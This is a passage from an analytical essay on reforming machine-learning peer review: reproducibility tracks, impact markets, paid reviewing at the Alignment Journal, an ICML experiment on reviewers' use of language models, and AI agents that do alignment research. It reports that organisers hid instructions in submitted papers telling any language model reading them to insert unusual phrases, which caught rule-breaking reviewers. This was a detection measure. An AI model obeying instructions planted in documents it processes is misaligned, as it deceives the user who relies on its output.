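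The Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026) is moving in the same direction. Before October 2026, its editors reviewed papers in one annual batch for the associated conference, and often had to assign reviewers by availability instead of expertise. They now accept submissions throughout the year and will continue to focus on technical correctness. Better-matched reviewers should make decisions less random, which would reduce the advantage of splitting a project into two small papers.

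Neither journal controls what employers reward. If a journal publishes every sound paper that interests somebody, a publication there does little to help a hiring committee choose between applicants. Students who need to stand out still have good reason to try a selective conference first.

### Replications and refutations

The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge began in 2018, when Joelle Pineau invited researchers to pick a published paper and try to reproduce its results. It became an official NeurIPS track in 2026. In NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*, the organisers acknowledge that the field's usual standard of novelty does not easily reward such work, and describe gradually increasing the rewards for it. They first published the studies in a specialist journal, then moved to TMLR in 2023 and held their own conference at Princeton in 2025.

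NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* limits the new track to papers that TMLR has already accepted, with minor revisions at most. The organisers then check that each paper suits the track. They welcome confirmations and partial replications as well as failures to reproduce a result, so a researcher can start a re-test without needing a particular outcome. This is an advantage over venues that select for surprising results.

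Two details limit what the track can do for alignment methods. It covers only papers that appeared at leading machine learning conferences or journals from 2025 onwards, which excludes DPO and SimPO from the 2026 edition because they are too old, and GRPO because it came from a company report. Authors present accepted papers at NeurIPS in Sydney, but the papers belong to TMLR's proceedings rather than NeurIPS's, so an employer who counts NeurIPS papers may not count them.

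The track's first papers were due to be presented in December 2026, so it is too early to know whether it has led more people to attempt replications. Even if it has, researchers will usually still get more citations from a popular new method than from a replication.

In 2025, Schaeffer and colleagues proposed that machine learning conferences create a "Refutations and Critiques" track for papers that challenge earlier research. This would give critics a reason to look for mistakes in well-known papers, and some of the prestige those papers earned. But a track that accepted only refutations would make methods look less reliable to its readers than they are. Suppose a group re-tests ten methods and finds that four of the reported gains are real. It could publish the six failures in the track but would have to publish the four confirmations elsewhere. A track that accepted both outcomes would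 avoid this problem.

### Separating publication from prestige

Sankaralingam (2025), in *The Impact Market to Save Conference Peer Review*, argues that conferences have two conflicting roles: spreading sound research and singling out a few researchers for jobs and grants. If conferences simply accepted more papers, employers would lose a signal they rely on and probably fall back on an applicant's university or personal contacts.

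Sankaralingam proposes to separate the two jobs in three steps:

- Reviewers accept every sound paper.
- Senior researchers invest a limited number of tokens in the papers they think will matter most.
- Three years later, the organisers compare these bets with citations, use of the released code and data, and influence on other fields. People who bet well get more influence in future rounds.

This would weaken the incentive to split projects, since two papers that receive no tokens would do little for a career. Most papers would probably receive few tokens. Sankaralingam reports that at one computer architecture conference in 2017, 10 of the 55 papers received about three-quarters of the citations.

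All the evidence for the proposal comes from simulations. Under the current system, simulated reviewers found 28% of the high-impact papers. The market found more than 85% when experts could choose which papers to bet on and how much to stake. With less skilled experts and a passive market, it did no better than ordinary reviewing. The results depend on how well experts can predict impact. Among papers accepted to NeurIPS 2014, review scores had almost no correlation with later citations. Sankaralingam cites that finding as a reason to replace the current system, but it also casts doubt on whether the same people would bet well.

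The impact score would be a poor guide to alignment methods in particular, because later authors cite a standard baseline whether or not it works. An expert trying to keep a good betting record might therefore back the next popular variant of DPO over a careful re-test. Sankaralingam wrote the proposal for conferences on computer systems, where soundness is often easy to check.

Zhong (2026), in *Want Better ML Reviews?*, proposes a smaller change, in which researchers earn credits for reviewing and use them at any participating conference. A standard review might earn 1 point and an emergency review 2. Reviewers could exchange 5 points for release from an assigned duty, 50 for an extra expert on a disputed paper, or 100 for conference registration. At those rates, someone writing five standard reviews per conference would need 20 conferences to earn one free registration, so the rates might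 need adjusting.

Zhong prefers credits to limits on submissions, because a research group can get around a limit by leaving minor contributors off the author list. Credits could well improve reviews, and an author with a controversial replication could use them to get a qualified reader. But they reward people for reviewing papers and don't directly affect which papers people write.

### How the Alignment Journal works

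The new Alignment Journal combines several of these ideas. Its founders plan to pay reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 per paper. They tried a simpler scheme for the proceedings of ODYSSEY, the 2025 conference in the ILIAD series. The table shows the ODYSSEY rates next to a possible starting point for the Alignment Journal.

| Payment | ODYSSEY | Alignment Journal |
|---|---|---|
| Useful review | $200 | $100, plus $20 per page |
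| Excellent review | $400 | Double the standard rate |
| Early review | No bonus | $100 for each week before the deadline |
| Reviewer abstract | $100 | $300 |

A standard review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn the reviewer $600. An excellent review of the same paper, delivered two weeks early and with an abstract, would earn $1,500. The founders consider an average of about $3,000 per paper reasonable, since a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce.

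ODYSSEY cost about $850 per paper, which covered 2.5 reviews at an average of $300 each and $100 for the abstract. The first reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slower to answer authors after the conference. This may mean that payment should depend on the whole discussion, or just that reviewers had worked faster under the conference deadlines. The trial shows that the scheme is practical, but not that payment improves reviews, because the founders reported no comparison with unpaid reviewers. When they described the trial, they also had not yet sent the payments or asked reviewers about them.

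The scheme would also be hard to extend to the largest conferences. At ODYSSEY's rates, reviews of the 21,575 papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2025 would have cost about $16 million. Some people can't accept the money, including many government researchers and foreign students on certain visas. The founders plan to let them direct it to a charity, but admit this is a weaker incentive.

The reviewer abstract may be the more useful idea for judging small contributions. One reviewer writes one to three paragraphs on the paper's strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work, and says who should read it. The authors don't have to agree with the abstract, but they may withdraw the paper if they can't accept it. The founders expected arguments over the ODYSSEY abstracts but saw very few.

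A conference that adopted reviewer abstracts could publish a modest method with a plain statement of how much it contributes, which an acceptance decision alone doesn't convey. For example, an abstract might say that a variant of DPO matches the original at its best settings but is less sensitive to careless tuning. Authors would then gain less by overstating their results.

### What the Alignment Journal will publish

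The Alignment Journal's editors accept papers on three criteria: correctness, insight into how intelligent systems work, and value to at least some alignment researchers. They don't require strict novelty, and will consider papers that bring existing ideas together. They decline most papers that introduce a benchmark without sending them to review, and do the same with papers on training techniques that lack a principled basis and rely mainly on benchmark performance. Most papers about DPO's successors would probably fall into the second group unless they also offered a theoretical result.

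The position on replications has shifted. After the first announcement, one founder said they did not yet plan to publish replications of empirical work because they wanted a narrow, theoretical scope at launch. The founder also personally thought replications mattered less in machine learning than in the physical sciences. The editors later published a scope that includes refutations of published results, and they say they would like more negative results.

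The journal still requires a refutation's main claim to matter independently of any particular model or benchmark. A counterexample to a supposed safety guarantee would easily meet this requirement, but a finding that two training methods tie on AlpacaEval 2 probably would not. Researchers will therefore still need TMLR or a conference to publish most re-tests.

The Alignment Journal opened to all submissions on 22 October 2026. Its home page then listed four papers under review, and the journal had apparently published none. Three of the four are theoretical and cover panels of AI reviewers that may themselves be misaligned, the danger of optimising for an imperfect version of human values, and whether capable agents must contain a model of their environment. The fourth reviews the weaknesses of methods for controlling superintelligent AI. The editors had found three of the nine reviewers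 they needed.

Those submissions suggest that the journal is attracting the kind of work its editors want, but four papers can't show whether the authors would have written anything different without it. The authors may have had the papers ready and lacked a suitable venue.

Early-career researchers also take a risk by publishing in such a new journal. They can't publish the same work again at a conference, and few academic employers will know the journal. The founders hope to make up for this with a respected editorial board and awards for the best papers. The journal accepts substantial expansions of conference papers, so a cautious student could submit to a conference first, but would still have to write something conference reviewers liked.

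### Reviewers who use language models

All these reforms assume that people read and judge the papers, but reviewers increasingly use language models. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized experiment at ICML 2026 on whether this affects decisions. The experiment barred some reviewers from using language models and allowed others to use them to understand a paper or polish their own writing, but not to judge the paper or draft the review.

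For 16,877 papers, the authors were willing to have reviewers with access to language models. Kim and colleagues moved a random tenth of these papers to the strict policy and compared them with the rest.

| | Language models banned | Limited use allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 1,686 | 15,191 |
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score, from 1 to 6 | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.57 | 3.55 |
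| Average length of review, in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |

The policy had almost no effect on decisions or scores. With a sample this size, the acceptance rates would be consistent with a true difference of up to about 3 percentage points. Kim and colleagues also randomly assigned some individual reviewers to one policy or the other. On 940 papers with reviewers from both groups, average scores differed by 0.002 points.

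Many reviewers ignored the rules, so this doesn't show that language models have no effect on reviewing. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted to using a language model. Of those allowed limited use, 36.5% reported using one in ways the policy prohibited. The true rates may be higher, since the survey left out reviewers the organisers had already caught.

The organisers hid instructions in the papers to catch reviewers who broke the rules on using language models. The instructions told any language model given the file to include two unusual phrases in its text. The organisers found 398 violators who had submitted papers of their own, and rejected 497 of those papers.

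An AI-text detector gives another estimate of compliance. It classified 48% of reviews as human-written among reviewers randomly assigned to the ban, compared with 35% among those assigned to limited use. Detectors often mistake polished human reviews for AI-written ones, so neither figure is precise. But the gap suggests that the policy changed behaviour, though perhaps in only a minority of reviews. A complete ban, or a policy that let models write whole reviews, might have had a larger effect.

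The averages could also hide changes in which papers reviewers preferred. If language models made reviewers kinder to method papers and harsher on re-tests, the overall acceptance rate might stay the same. Kim and colleagues did not report results by type of paper, and it would be useful if future experiments did.

Other conferences have used AI more openly. The founders of the Alignment Journal describe a trial at the AI conference AAAI-26, in which each of 22,977 submissions received one clearly labelled AI review with no score. The reviews cost less than $1 per paper. In 5,834 survey responses, people rated the AI reviews above human ones on six of nine measures, and the lead in finding technical errors was among the largest. The AI reviews were weak at judging novelty and significance. If that pattern persists, AI reviewers would be better suited to TMLR, where reviewers mainly judge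 whether the evidence supports the claims, than to a conference where they must also judge novelty.

### When AI agents do the research

AI agents can already do much of the work behind an incremental method paper. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes agents built with Claude Opus 4.8, each working on one of ten problems, such as deception, sycophancy or compliance with jailbreaks. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method and data, trained a model for about 30 minutes on a single processor, and kept trying to improve the model's scores on safety benchmarks.

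The best methods clearly reduced the failures and mostly preserved the models' general abilities. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer automated audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks, and the best agents outperformed them. Starting the agents with human ideas didn't help. Eight hours is a short time for a person to develop a method, but conferences could soon receive many papers that took an agent even less time.

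Some venues already welcome such papers. *Mirror* is an automated journal in which language models carry out and write up all the research, mostly on interpretability. *aiXiv* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform that accepts a paper if at least three of five AI reviewers vote for it, and lets authors revise and resubmit. Suppose each reviewer has a 30% chance of voting for a weak paper and the votes are independent. The paper then has a 16% chance of being accepted in one round and a 51% chance within four. An agent can resubmit with almost no effort, so persistence could matter more there than at a human conference.

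When experiments are easy to run, it is also easier to find a gain by luck. If errors are independent, picking the best of ten equally good settings on AlpacaEval 2 gives an apparent gain of about 2.7 points. This rises to about 4.4 points with 100 settings and about 5.7 with 1,000. An agent could try that many settings without anyone intending to mislead. The sensible defence is to test the final method on something the agent has never used for tuning, as Chen and colleagues did.

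The same agents could make re-tests much cheaper. At $3 per processor-hour, the price Li assumed in the study of DPO variants, a 30-minute training run costs $1.50. Suppose a checker tries 24 settings each for the new method and the baseline, about as many per method as Gorbatovski and colleagues usually tried. The training would cost $72, plus the cost of running the agent and scoring the models. Researchers would rarely have to spend months finding out whether an incremental method was better than its baseline.

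Re-tests cost more on larger models. The controlled comparison of DPO and its successors used about $47,000 worth of processor time, and having an agent write all the code would not have lowered that bill by much. Because a fair re-test has to tune both methods being compared, new methods may continue to appear faster than anyone can test them, particularly at the scale companies care about.

Researchers also still have more incentive to invent methods than to check them. Inventing a method with an agent can add a paper to a résumé, whereas a $72 re-test of someone else's method may lead to little more than a forum post. The NeurIPS reproducibility track helps a little by welcoming studies that use AI to replicate papers. But if agents produce thousands of small methods, a separate paper for each re-test would only add to reviewers' work.

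It would make more sense for conferences to run the re-tests during review. If every NeurIPS submission in 2025 had needed 48 training runs of this size, the processor time would have cost about $1.6 million, a tenth of the cost of paying reviewers at ODYSSEY's rates. This is only a rough guide, because many papers need far larger experiments and others need none. A conference could start with small method papers whose authors supply working code. Authors who knew that someone would tune the baseline properly would have less reason to submit a gain that came from unequal tuning.

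The organisers would have to let authors respond to a failed re-test, since the re-testing agent could have made a mistake. They should also check a sample of re-tests by hand, because the agent may miss the same errors as the agent that wrote the paper. With those precautions, automated re-tests look like a better response to automated method papers than a ban on AI, which ICML could not enforce even on its own reviewers.

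Automated re-tests would do less to change which problems people study. Chen and colleagues chose failures with public benchmarks partly because success was easy to measure, and contrasted them with harder problems such as eliciting a model's hidden knowledge. Agents will probably produce the most papers on topics that already have the most benchmarks. This could free human researchers to work on other topics, but only if employers and funders support people who may have nothing to publish for a year or two.
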